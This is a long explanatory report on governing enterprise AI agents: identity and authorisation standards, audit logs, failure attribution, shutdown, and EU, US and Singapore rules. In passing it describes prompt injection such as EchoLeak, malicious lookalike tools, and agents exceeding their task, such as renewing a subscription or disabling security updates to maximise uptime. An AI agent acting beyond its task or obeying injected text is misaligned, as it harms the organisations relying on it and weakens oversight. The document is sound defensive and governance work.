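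Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper that the US agency NIST published on 5 February. The paper's open questions include how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need, and how to decide whether a user may see what an agent has assembled from many sources. A user might be allowed to read each source but not the combined result.

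The proposed project covers agents inside organisations and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. It also excludes retrieval-augmented generation. That could leave out an assistant that only searches documents and answers questions, as Copilot did at the time of EchoLeak. Such an assistant still reads private records with its user's permissions.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference talk, reports that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration as planned. The project's web page under its new name, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), summarizes the comments and invites further feedback. NIST intends to produce a practice guide with worked examples, so the project would not create a new standard even if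 completed.

Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that companies answering NIST's separate request for information on agent security agreed on the main elements, namely unique verifiable credentials, narrowly scoped authorisation and revocation at machine speed. It also reports a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some of these companies, including Okta and Cloudflare, sell identity or access products and would benefit from such requirements. However, their proposals closely match the advice of the Five Eyes agencies, which don't sell such products.

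### When a permitted action is wrong

Access control determines whether an agent is allowed to take an action, not whether it should. OpenAI's invoice agent stayed within its payment limits when it tried to renew a subscription, but the renewal was outside its task. OpenAI expects an employee in the same position to recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software to stop because the renewal does not match its rules.

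A scope of "pay approved vendors up to $500" permits the mistaken renewal, but the more precise "pay invoice 1042" would block it. If invoice 1042 is forged, however, paying it is still within the clerk's rights, the agent's grant and the task. No credential shows whether an invoice is genuine, so the company needs to check this separately, for example by comparing the invoice with a delivery record.

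A person's approval can fill some of the gap if it is tied to the credential. Kasselman and colleagues require the authorisation server to confirm the approval, for example by sending a request to the user's phone, and then issue a grant for the action. They do not consider a click in the agent's own interface sufficient, because the payment system would have to trust the agent's software to report accurately that someone had agreed.

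### The cost of narrow permissions

The narrower the permissions, the more often an agent will lack one that it legitimately needs. Suppose a task requires 20 different permissions and the company anticipates each with a probability of 98%. If these chances are independent, the probability that the agent can finish without stopping is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

About a third of tasks would then fail or need at least one approval. A hundred such tasks would produce about 40 requests. These figures are illustrative, and neither OpenAI nor NIST reports how often narrow permissions interrupt real work.

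IMDA warns that frequent approval requests can also lead users to approve by habit. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send a user login prompts until the user accepts one. An agent's request for more information can also lead a user to type in a password, which gives the agent the borrowed login that the company was trying to avoid. One remedy is to have the user approve the agent's planned actions at the start. This reduces interruptions, but the user has to judge the actions before knowing what the agent will find.

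Refusing every unexpected request also carries risk. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. For example, a clerk who cannot get the company's agent to finish an invoice may give a personal agent the clerk's own password. The company would then have less control than if it had given its own agent slightly broader access. OpenAI suggests telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

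How long a grant of access lasts should depend on the action it allows. A company can reasonably give an invoice agent access to all purchase orders for a day, because an unnecessary look at an order usually does little harm. Releasing payments and exporting customer records should require a new grant each time, even if this delays the work. OpenAI recommends starting with a clearly defined purpose and adding permissions as evidence accumulates that the limits work. Each added permission should have an expiry date, or the agent will eventually have the broad access the company set out to avoid.

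## Monitoring and shutting down agents in each architecture

An organisation can monitor or stop an agent only if it knows the agent exists. It also needs records of what the agent read and did, and control over the software and credentials the agent depends on. The vendor usually holds most of the records for an embedded agent, while the owner of the laptop or server holds them for a standalone agent. In a multi-agent system, each team or company may hold only its own part of the records, so nobody can follow the work from the first request to the final effect.

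### Finding the agents first

OpenAI recommends an inventory that lists each agent's owner, its purpose, the data and systems it can reach, and the actions it can take. A company can unintentionally leave agents off this list, for example when a vendor adds one to software the company already uses or an employee installs one on a work laptop.

The company therefore has to search for agents in several places. Contracts and administrator settings can reveal embedded agents, lists of installed programs can reveal those on laptops, and service accounts can reveal those on servers. The company also has to record which agents can call one another, because a list of agents alone would not have shown the route between the two agents in the ServiceNow case.

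The best evidence of how inventories fail comes from the IRS, the US tax agency. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, compared the IRS's list of AI uses with documents and interviews. The list had 126 active entries in June 2025, but it omitted tools that criminal investigators used under contract. It had also left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. Eleven other uses took at least a year to appear on the list.

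Procurement staff told the auditors that searching contracts for AI-related words could miss some uses, because contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology behind it. The audit covers AI in general, but an agent inside a supplier's service would be just as easy to miss.

Surveys suggest that the problem is common, though they are weaker evidence. In an online survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, 82% of the 418 respondents said their organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% said this had happened several times. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

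In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the vendor Strata, 21% of organisations had a real-time registry of their agents and 32% relied on records that were not real-time. Neither survey shows what share of agents goes unrecorded. A company that found one forgotten script counts the same in the 82% as one that found a hundred agents.

### Who can see what

An investigator may need records of the prompts the model received, the tool calls it made, the data it read and the effects of its actions. This table shows who usually holds these records.

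| Architecture | Prompts and tool calls | Data reads | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded agent | The vendor, which decides what the customer can see | The vendor, and the customer through any audit log | The customer, for changes to its records in the host |
| Agent on a laptop or in a browser | The device's owner; the model provider also receives the prompts | The device's owner for local files; each website for its own data | The device's owner for local changes; each outside service for the rest |
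| Agent on a server | The server's operator; the model provider also receives the prompts | The operator and the owners of the databases | The operator and the systems the agent changes |
| Several agents in one organisation | The organisation, often in a separate log for each agent | The organisation | The organisation, and any outside service it uses |
| Agents of different organisations | Each organisation, for its own agent | Each organisation, for its own data | Each organisation, for its own systems |

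OpenAI's guide describes three sources of records that a company can combine if it runs its own agent. A gateway that checks access requests can record what the agent tried to do. Software on the laptop or server can record the machine's state at the time. The harness can record the action's purpose and the credentials the agent used. If a provider runs the agent, the company has to find out before an incident which of these records the provider will supply.

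Even a company that runs its own agent may lack a record of what the agent's actions did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that tools may operate outside the part of the system that the operator monitors. For example, the harness might record a request to pay a supplier, but only the bank's records can confirm that the money moved.

### What Microsoft's Copilot log records

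Microsoft 365 Copilot has one of the better-documented audit logs for an embedded agent. According to Microsoft, each entry records who used Copilot, when, and in which application, such as Word or Outlook. It can also include the agent's name and version and the model behind it. The entry lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed. For each one, it records whether Copilot read, created or modified it, whether a policy blocked access, and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in it.

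The list of resources would help investigators after an attack like EchoLeak. If they knew which email carried the attacker's instructions, they could find every log entry in which Copilot read that email and see which confidential files Copilot opened for the same answer.

The log does not contain the text of the conversation. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, it keeps only an identifier for the transcript, and a separate Microsoft security product attempts to retrieve the text. According to a Microsoft training page, the log also omits the identity of the user's device. An investigator may therefore know that Copilot opened a salary file but not what the employee asked or which computer they used.

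Coverage also varies by type of agent. In Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026), an administrator found that the log recorded administrators' changes, such as deploying or removing an agent, for Copilot Studio agents but not for Microsoft's prebuilt agents or those from other companies. The administrator could not trace what had happened to one wrongly deployed agent. This was a single test in February 2026, and Microsoft may have extended the log since. Entries last up to 180 days, or a year with a more expensive licence.

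### Joining principal, agent, task, action and effect

To establish responsibility, a record has to connect the principal who asked for the work, the agent that did it, the task, the action and the effect. For a payment, these might be the clerk, the payment agent, settling invoice 1042, a call to the bank and $9,000 leaving the account. An investigator needs the task to tell whether the clerk wanted this payment, and the effect to tell whether the payment went through or the bank blocked it.

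Delegation often breaks the connection between an agent's action and a person. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records one agent's request to an outside service but not that another agent assigned the task. Surapani and colleagues point out that every agent in such a chain may have a valid identity, so the request looks legitimate even though nobody can trace it to a person. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 28% of organisations in the Strata survey could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or a system in all their environments. The share that could always trace them to a person may be lower.

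*Auditable Agents* proposes measuring the fraction of actions whose whole chain is recoverable:

$$\text{attribution completeness} = \frac{\text{actions with a fully recovered chain}}{\text{all actions}}$$

The measure helps find gaps, but it gives every action the same weight. A company that can trace all 990 of its searches but none of its 10 payments scores 99%. Companies should therefore calculate the figure separately for actions that move money, change records or send data outside the company.

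*SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents, distinguishes the agent that chose an action from the agent that carried it out. If an orchestrator told a payment agent to pay the wrong supplier, investigators who saw only the payment agent's name in the log would look in the wrong place. SARC also records which rules the system checked and the result of each check.

### One wrong payment through three agents

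Suppose that a supplier's account number ends in 4417, but the company pays $9,000 into an account ending in 4471. An intake agent read the invoice, a matching agent compared it with the purchase order, and a payment agent sent the money. Each has its own log:

| Agent | Entry in its log |
|---|---|
| Intake | Read invoice 1042; passed on $9,000 and account 4471 |
| Matching | Matched invoice 1042 to its order; marked it ready to pay |
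| Payment | Paid $9,000 to account 4471 |

The wrong number first appears in the intake agent's log, but the intake agent may not have caused the error. It may have misread the invoice, or it may have correctly copied a number that a fraudster had changed. The matching agent may have ignored the supplier's record on file, or its instructions may have told it to compare only the amounts, in which case the fault lies with whoever wrote them. The three logs would be identical in all of these cases because they contain only the agents' outputs, not their inputs.

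To tell these explanations apart, the company would need the original invoice, the supplier's record as it stood at the time, each agent's instructions and the exact messages between the agents. If the agents were handling many invoices at once, a shared task number would link the entries for each invoice.

Even complete records do not settle which agent to blame, because there are different rules for assigning blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, blame the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If $Z$ is 1 for a failed task and 0 for a successful one, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the failed run $\tau$ with the mistake at step $t$ corrected, the decisive step is

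$$t^{*} = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}$$

Under this rule, the intake agent is at fault if it misread the number. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead blame a later agent that was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. Under their rule, the matching agent is at fault for the same payment if it was supposed to check account numbers. A company trying to prevent a repeat should examine both steps, whichever rule it prefers.

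If the three agents belonged to different companies, each company would also have to trust the others' logs. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that the user sign the original request, including which agents may work on it and by when. Each agent then signs its own step and links it cryptographically to the previous one, so an outside auditor can reconstruct the sequence. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) similarly aims to let a neutral party verify the record in a dispute between two organisations without trusting either. A signed entry can still be false, so the auditor would also need the invoice.

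### How accurately software can find the cause

Researchers have tested whether language models can use a log to identify the agent responsible for a failure. Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, roughly 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels.

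*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) improved on the first results by reconstructing how information passed between the agents. Its method traces the failure backwards, picks up to four suspect steps and asks a model whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply gave the logs to newer models, including Claude Opus 5, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a separate benchmark of 220 failures, to measure how much complete records help.

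| Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When, best results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, Who&When, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, Who&When, generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5, hand-built system | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5, generated systems | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Chen and colleagues, TraceElephant, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
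| Chen and colleagues, TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Finding the step is harder in the hand-built system, whose logs average 29 steps, compared with 9 for the generated systems. On the hand-built logs, Opus 5 usually named the right agent but chose the wrong step almost two times out of three. All the hand-built scores in this study are multiples of 1/28, which suggests there were only 28 test cases, so a lead of a few points over another model means little.

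Chen and colleagues give the strongest argument for recording more than agents' outputs. The same method identified the step that caused a failure much more often when it also had the agents' inputs and information about how the system was set up. They also re-examined the Who&When dataset, which contains only outputs, and concluded that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures, so better models cannot fully make up for the missing records.

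Most of these benchmarks use failed research questions and coding tasks, not payments or attacks, and they assume that one agent was responsible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the agent is not always at fault. A broken software package, a missing permission or a faulty test can make a correct action look like an error, so investigators should rule these out before blaming the agent. If the evidence fits several causes, they should record the cause as "unresolved". Automated attribution is currently accurate enough to suggest which steps an investigator should read first, but not to decide which supplier should pay for a loss.

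### Four parts of stopping an agent

Closing an agent's window or ending its process may not stop everything it started. A full shutdown has four parts:

- **Ending the process** stops the agent's loop. A token it has already passed to another service may still work.
- **Revoking credentials** prevents further access once every service has stopped accepting them. It does not necessarily stop an export that is already under way.
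- **Halting delegated work** requires finding every agent that received part of the task, including any that those agents started.
- **Reversing effects** means restoring changed records, cancelling orders or recovering money.

Suppose an agent wrongly changes 30 records a minute. Someone notices after 5 minutes and ends the process 10 minutes later, by which time the agent has changed 450 records. If the agent has passed the same work to a helper whose token is valid for another 20 minutes, the helper could change 600 more. The company could prevent those further changes by revoking the helper's token when it ends the first process.

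*SARC* would make this easier by checking the authority of the whole chain at each action. If the company withdrew the first agent's access, the helper would lose its access at the next request but keep any data it had already read.

What a customer can do depends on the architecture:

| Architecture | End the process | Revoke credentials | Halt delegated work | Reverse effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
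| Embedded agent | Only through the vendor's controls | The user's access and approved connectors; the vendor controls its own tokens | Only through the vendor's controls | As far as the host keeps earlier versions |
| Agent on a laptop, in a browser or on a server | Yes | Yes for the company's own accounts; outside services must end their own sessions | Yes on its own machines | From backups; outside services must undo their own changes |
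| Several agents in one organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it knows which agents received work | Yes for its own records |
| Agents of different organisations | Its own agent only | Those it issued | Only by asking the other side or a shared platform | By agreement or through a dispute process |

Administrators can block and remove agents embedded in Microsoft 365, according to a notice from Microsoft. The customer should test whether blocking an agent also ends tasks that are already running. With connectors, the vendor may have to act as well, as Salesloft and Salesforce did when they revoked Drift's tokens.

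The owner of a laptop has the most direct control over an agent running on it, but often the least control over the agent's effects. Turning off the computer does not recall an email or restore a gym member's place on a waiting list. Some effects, such as disclosing confidential information, are permanent in every architecture. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend classifying actions by how reversible they are and requiring a person's approval before any action where an error could cause serious harm. They also recommend keeping the ability to return an agent to an earlier version, but this does not restore the records that the faulty version changed.

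OpenAI advises companies to revoke only as much of an agent's authority as is needed to contain the problem, so that other work can continue, and to practise doing so before giving agents broad autonomy. Automatic responses should include only steps the company has approved in advance. Pausing a payment agent is a reasonable step to approve, but deleting its recent work could destroy evidence and valid records.

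Companies also need to shut down agents that work properly but are no longer needed. Only 21% of respondents in the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents. An unused agent may still have valid credentials, and its activity may go unmonitored.

### Volume, speed and privacy

Agents can produce more records than people can read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that logs of long reasoning chains are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes the important parts hard to find. They also warn that agents can work faster than human monitors can follow.

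Automatic alerts help, but harmful actions are rare, so most alerts may be false. Suppose that a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless actions. The share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 999{,}990} \approx 0.9\%$$

In this illustrative example, reviewers would receive about 1,009 alerts a day, nine of them real. Checking them all at two minutes each would take almost 34 hours, so a company should review payments and outgoing data before routine searches. Limits in the payment system matter more when agents work quickly, because the limits apply before anyone has read an alert.

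Detailed records create a privacy risk. A complete log of a personnel agent's prompts could expose employees' salaries and medical details to anyone with access to the log. OpenAI recommends keeping references to the data and the decisions about each action, while removing or protecting sensitive content. Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit entries separate from the text of conversations, which has a similar effect.

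Protecting data by not keeping an agent's full inputs makes failures harder to explain, since Chen and colleagues found that missing inputs reduced accuracy. A company could keep full inputs only for tasks that can move money, change important records or send data outside the company. It could store them separately, let investigators open them only for a specific incident and delete them after a fixed period. For an agent that searches public web pages, a list of the pages it read would usually be enough.

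## Standards, laws and responsibility by type of deployment

Official documents on AI agents rarely distinguish embedded agents from standalone ones. In the US, NIST plans separate security guidance for single agents and multi-agent systems but has published neither. Singapore treats architecture as one risk factor among several, while in the EU a company's duties depend mainly on the agent's purpose. Architecture matters more for deciding who must carry out those duties, because it affects who builds the agent, who configures it and who holds its records.

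### NIST's planned overlays

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls on matters such as access and logging. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one technology by selecting controls, changing or adding to them, and setting values such as how often to review an account. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, which cover single agents, multi-agent systems, generative assistants, predictive systems and the work of developers.

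NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new name does not limit the overlays to unusually powerful systems. NIST left its older documents unaltered, so anyone looking for federal guidance has to search for both terms.

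When NIST updated the project's page that day, it listed no draft or final overlay for either kind of agent system. NIST had released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive overlay in January 2026, but the agent overlays are still only proposals with short descriptions.

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes single-agent and multi-agent systems in nearly identical terms. Both make decisions and act with limited human supervision, and the multi-agent version adds that the agents cooperate and coordinate. That addition fits a group of agents inside one company better than a buyer's agent bargaining with a seller's. The single-agent category is broad. DHInsights gives enterprise copilots and coding assistants as examples, so an assistant in an office suite and an agent on a laptop could share an overlay. Only the vendor can isolate the office assistant, so a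 useful overlay would have to specify which controls the vendor must supply and which the customer must.

NIST also asked the public about agent security in January 2026. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May as NIST AI 800-5, reports wide agreement among commenters that agents present new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

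According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, almost all commenters, including Amazon and Microsoft, wanted NIST to add agent-specific material to its existing frameworks instead of creating a separate one. The overlays would do this, and would save these companies money because they already work with the existing frameworks. M3AAWG, an industry group whose members include internet, email and hosting providers, told NIST it was seeing deployments with "far too much access" and too little containment. The comments show what concerns the industry but don't measure how often agents cause harm.

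In November, NIST released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an agent-focused classification of attacks. The draft is open for comment until 18 December. It sorts attacks by factors such as the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the stage of the system's life, and describes ways to reduce the damage. Security teams can use it to agree on terms, but they would still need something like an overlay to turn those terms into a set of controls.

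### Do existing frameworks cover multi-agent systems?

Without a multi-agent overlay, companies have to rely on more general frameworks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to NIST's request, scored 16 of these frameworks against 193 threats in nine categories and found that none covered a majority of any category. Coverage was weakest for non-determinism (the same agents can act differently on the same input) and data leakage. The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation, scored highest overall, at 65.3%.

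These findings seem to contradict each other. An overall score is an average across the categories, so a framework cannot cover 65.3% of all the threats while covering less than half of every category. The explanation may be the three-point scale. The reported averages, such as 1.231 for non-determinism, fit a scale from 1 to 3 on which 1 means no coverage. If the percentage is a share of the maximum score, 65.3% corresponds to an average of 1.96, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. Setting no coverage to zero gives

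$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1.96 - 1}{3 - 1} = 48\%$$

On this reading, the best framework's coverage is just under half, which resolves the contradiction. The same correction gives average coverage of about 12% for non-determinism and 17% for data leakage.

The list of threats is a more serious problem. Nguyen and his co-authors used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, and one professional with an agentic AI certificate from NVIDIA did the initial expert review. The prompts required the model to explain how each threat differed from risks that NIST's publications already covered. That helps find new threats, but it puts any framework that focuses on known ones at a disadvantage.

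Some of the 193 threats also overlap. Several describe approval screens or dashboards that hide what an agent's tools are doing, and two concern the same problem with inline suggestions. If every item has the same weight, a framework that omits this subject loses points several times. The count also does not reflect severity. Hijacking a keyboard shortcut on an approval screen counts the same as argument injection, in which an attacker's text reaches a second agent's tool as an input.

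The study makes it plausible that general frameworks cover too little of what happens between agents, but the scores are not a sound basis for choosing between frameworks. A company would learn more by listing the ways its own agents can affect one another and checking whether a framework includes a control for each.

### The Five Eyes guidance and actual use

Six agencies from the five countries of the Five Eyes alliance published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They group the risks into five kinds:

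- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the operator connects an unvetted component, separates agents poorly or checks permissions only at start-up.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted, or an attacker manipulates it. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
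- **Structure:** the connections between agents, tools and outside services spread faults. An attacker can also publish a malicious tool under a name that resembles a legitimate one.
- **Accountability:** opaque decisions and scattered logs make it hard to establish what caused an action.

All five types of risk can affect any architecture, although structural and accountability risks tend to grow with the number of agents. The agencies sort their advice by role rather than by architecture. The design advice is mainly for developers, and the advice on daily operation is for vendors and operators.

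Their most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would rule out the invoice assistant from the earlier example, because it handles bank details and prepares payments. It would also rule out an office assistant that searches confidential mail, even if it can only answer questions. They also want organisations to consider simpler solutions first, including dropping a repetitive task that has little value.

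Organisations already go well beyond this limit, as the agencies acknowledge. They note at the start of their guidance that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". Some of their recommendations also assume riskier uses. For example, they recommend requiring a person's approval for high-stakes actions, in addition to agreement among several agents.

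In November 2026 the OCC (2026), the US federal regulator of national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI in activities such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Controls could become stricter as the possible consequences grow, with less autonomy, more human oversight and more independent testing, but the framework does not tell banks to keep agents away from these tasks. According to the OCC, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

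The two positions are easier to reconcile as advice for different organisations. Banks already have risk departments, auditors and supervisors, whereas the Five Eyes agencies also write for organisations that may have none of these. It is sensible for those organisations to start with low-risk tasks. The agencies recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases, but they do not explain when, if ever, a sensitive task becomes acceptable. The OCC's approach is more useful to a company that has already given agents sensitive tasks, because it relates each control to the harm a failure could do.

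### How Singapore bounds the risk

Singapore's IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework sets out good practice rather than legal duties. It distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (its freedom to decide how to pursue a goal). An agent that follows a fixed procedure can still do great damage if one step is a large payment.

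A company first assesses how severe a failure would be and how likely it is. Severity depends on the agent's field of work, its access to sensitive data and external systems, the range of its actions, and whether they are reversible. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, its exposure to external systems, its reliance on an outside provider, and the complexity of the task and the whole system. External systems affect both severity and likelihood because they can send an agent malicious instructions and receive data that it leaks.

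Architecture affects the last two likelihood factors. An embedded agent scores worse on reliance on an outside provider, and a group of agents that make decisions together and hand work to one another scores worse on complexity. But IMDA doesn't assign weights to the factors, so two companies could assess the same agent and reach different conclusions.

The company then sets limits on three things:

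- **Tools and systems:** the agent's access follows the rule of least privilege.
- **Autonomy:** for routine work, the agent follows a set procedure.
- **Area of impact:** the company can take the agent offline, and high-risk work such as running code happens in an isolated environment.

If a company has to rely on instructions in a prompt instead of enforced limits, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review. Some risk will remain, and the company has to decide whether to accept it.

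Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of the banking group OCBC, limited the autonomy of a system that drafts memos on the sources of clients' wealth. Its agents extract information from tax filings and company reports, draft the memo and check it. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and people review the work at critical points and make the final decision. The system does not fit the Five Eyes advice because client tax filings are sensitive. The limits on autonomy mainly help prevent wrong decisions about clients, rather than leaks of their filings.

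By default, the pharmaceutical company MSD restricts agents embedded in an outside vendor's software to that vendor's own products. MSD reasons that the vendor has tested its agent there, but may not have tested actions that cross into other systems. The rule would help stop an agent from copying records from one vendor's product into another's. It would have done less against EchoLeak, because Microsoft's assistant leaked data through one of Microsoft's own services. Neither case study measures how many incidents the companies' limits prevented.

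### Responsibility along Singapore's supply chain

IMDA describes a supply chain that runs from model developers through platform providers and system providers to the deployer and its users. Other companies supply tools, such as MCP servers. One organisation can have several roles. A bank that builds an agent and gives it to its staff is both system provider and deployer.

Deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, even if another company built them. IMDA therefore advises deployers to settle security, performance guarantees and data protection in the contract. They should also ask vendors to disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data, and to provide features such as narrowly scoped keys and logs of tool calls. If a vendor does not provide these, deployers should find another product, build their own or give the agent less sensitive work.

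A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small firm that buys an office suite will usually have to accept the standard contract. Its realistic options are then to restrict the agent or leave it off.

Deployers also need to divide responsibility internally. The accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft parts of internal reports, but it assigns responsibility by function instead of by agent. The owner of the use case is responsible for whether the system is appropriate and has enough human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, the development team maintains and monitors the system, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. The owner of the use case stays accountable whichever agent caused an error, which avoids a common difficulty in multi-agent systems, where each agent's owner can blame another agent's mistake.

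### The same design under EU law

The EU's AI Act does not define "agent", but it regulates AI systems, a category broad enough to include agents of every architecture. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the legal duties that apply to an agent depend on the field it is used in, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects.

Suppose a company has an agent that reads documents, compares them with a list of requirements, updates a database and sends emails. If the documents are invoices, the main legal concern is the personal data of employees and suppliers. If they are job applications, the same design is a high-risk system. Its provider then has to meet requirements on risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues work through several common uses:

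| Use | What the agent does | Main EU duties |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Extracts data, matches orders, triggers payments | Data protection |
| Creditworthiness | Assesses whether people are likely to repay | High-risk duties under the AI Act; data protection |
| Recruitment | Screens and ranks applicants, drafts rejections | High-risk duties under the AI Act; data protection, including rules on automated decisions |
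| Customer service | Answers questions, changes orders, issues refunds | Transparency; data protection; high-risk duties if it is part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Transparency; the Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into products with digital elements |

The AI Act's risk classes reflect possible harm to people's safety and rights, so a company cannot use them to rank security risks. The invoice agent could move far more money than the recruitment agent and still be subject to fewer requirements under the Act. A coding agent with administrator access is not high-risk under the Act merely because a hijacker could do great damage with it.

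The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws. An assistant inside recruitment software falls under the earlier date because of what it does. Being embedded in a host application does not by itself make it AI in a product of that kind. Data protection law already applies to all of these agents.

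Architecture can still make the high-risk duties harder to meet. A person has to be able to oversee the system, which is harder when several agents divide the work and pass on only summaries. Architecture can also make the cybersecurity duty harder to meet, which Nannini and colleagues argue requires a provider to enforce limits on an agent's privileges outside the model. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace. An agent with long-term memory, or one that chooses new tools as it works, is more likely to have this problem than one with a fixed procedure.

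They advise providers to start with an inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people instead of classifying its architecture. In a multi-agent system, the inventory has to include every agent that can join the task. Much of this is legal interpretation. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and most of the technical standards were still unpublished drafts.

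### Who is responsible in each architecture

EU law separates the model from the system built on it. The developer of a general-purpose model has duties for the model, however others deploy it. The provider of an agent has duties for the complete system, and the deployer has its own duties if the system is high-risk. A company that uses a vendor's recruitment assistant is normally only a deployer, while a company that builds its own can be both provider and deployer.

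Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer can also become a provider by changing an agent's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. If the company in the earlier example redirects its invoice agent to job applications, it takes on the provider's duties even though it did not write the software. This is easier to do by accident with a general-purpose standalone agent, which accepts almost any task, than with an assistant confined to accounting software.

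In the table below, "law" means the AI Act. System duties marked "if high-risk" will apply from the postponed dates. "Contract" covers matters that bind the parties only if they agree to them, and "advice" comes mainly from IMDA and the Five Eyes agencies.

| Architecture | Model developer | Platform or agent vendor | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded agent | Law: duties for general-purpose models | Law: provider's duties if high-risk. Contract: security, logs, notice of changes | Law: deployer's duties if high-risk. Advice: restrict the data and systems it can reach | Advice: follow the usage policy and report faults |
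| Standalone agent | Law: the same model duties | Law: provider's duties if it supplies a high-risk system. Contract: support and data handling | Law: deployer's duties if high-risk, and the provider's if it built the agent. Advice: isolate the agent | Advice: keep it away from sensitive files and accounts |
| Several agents in one organisation | Law: the same model duties | Law: provider's duties if it supplies a high-risk system. Contract: records and default connections | Law: often both provider's and deployer's duties if high-risk. Advice: separate the agents' permissions | Advice: check the final result |
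| Agents of different organisations | Law: the same model duties | Law: provider's duties for any high-risk system it supplies. Contract: membership rules and disputes | Law: duties for its own agent if high-risk. Contract: terms with the other side | Advice: set limits that require approval |

Responsibility is least clear for companies that supply platforms for building agents. IMDA distinguishes them from the companies that build agents on those platforms, whereas the AI Act's main roles are model provider, system provider and deployer. If a customer assembles a recruitment agent from a platform's ready-made parts, both companies may have shaped how it ranks applicants. Their contract should state who tests the finished agent and who keeps its logs, although it cannot remove either company's legal duties.

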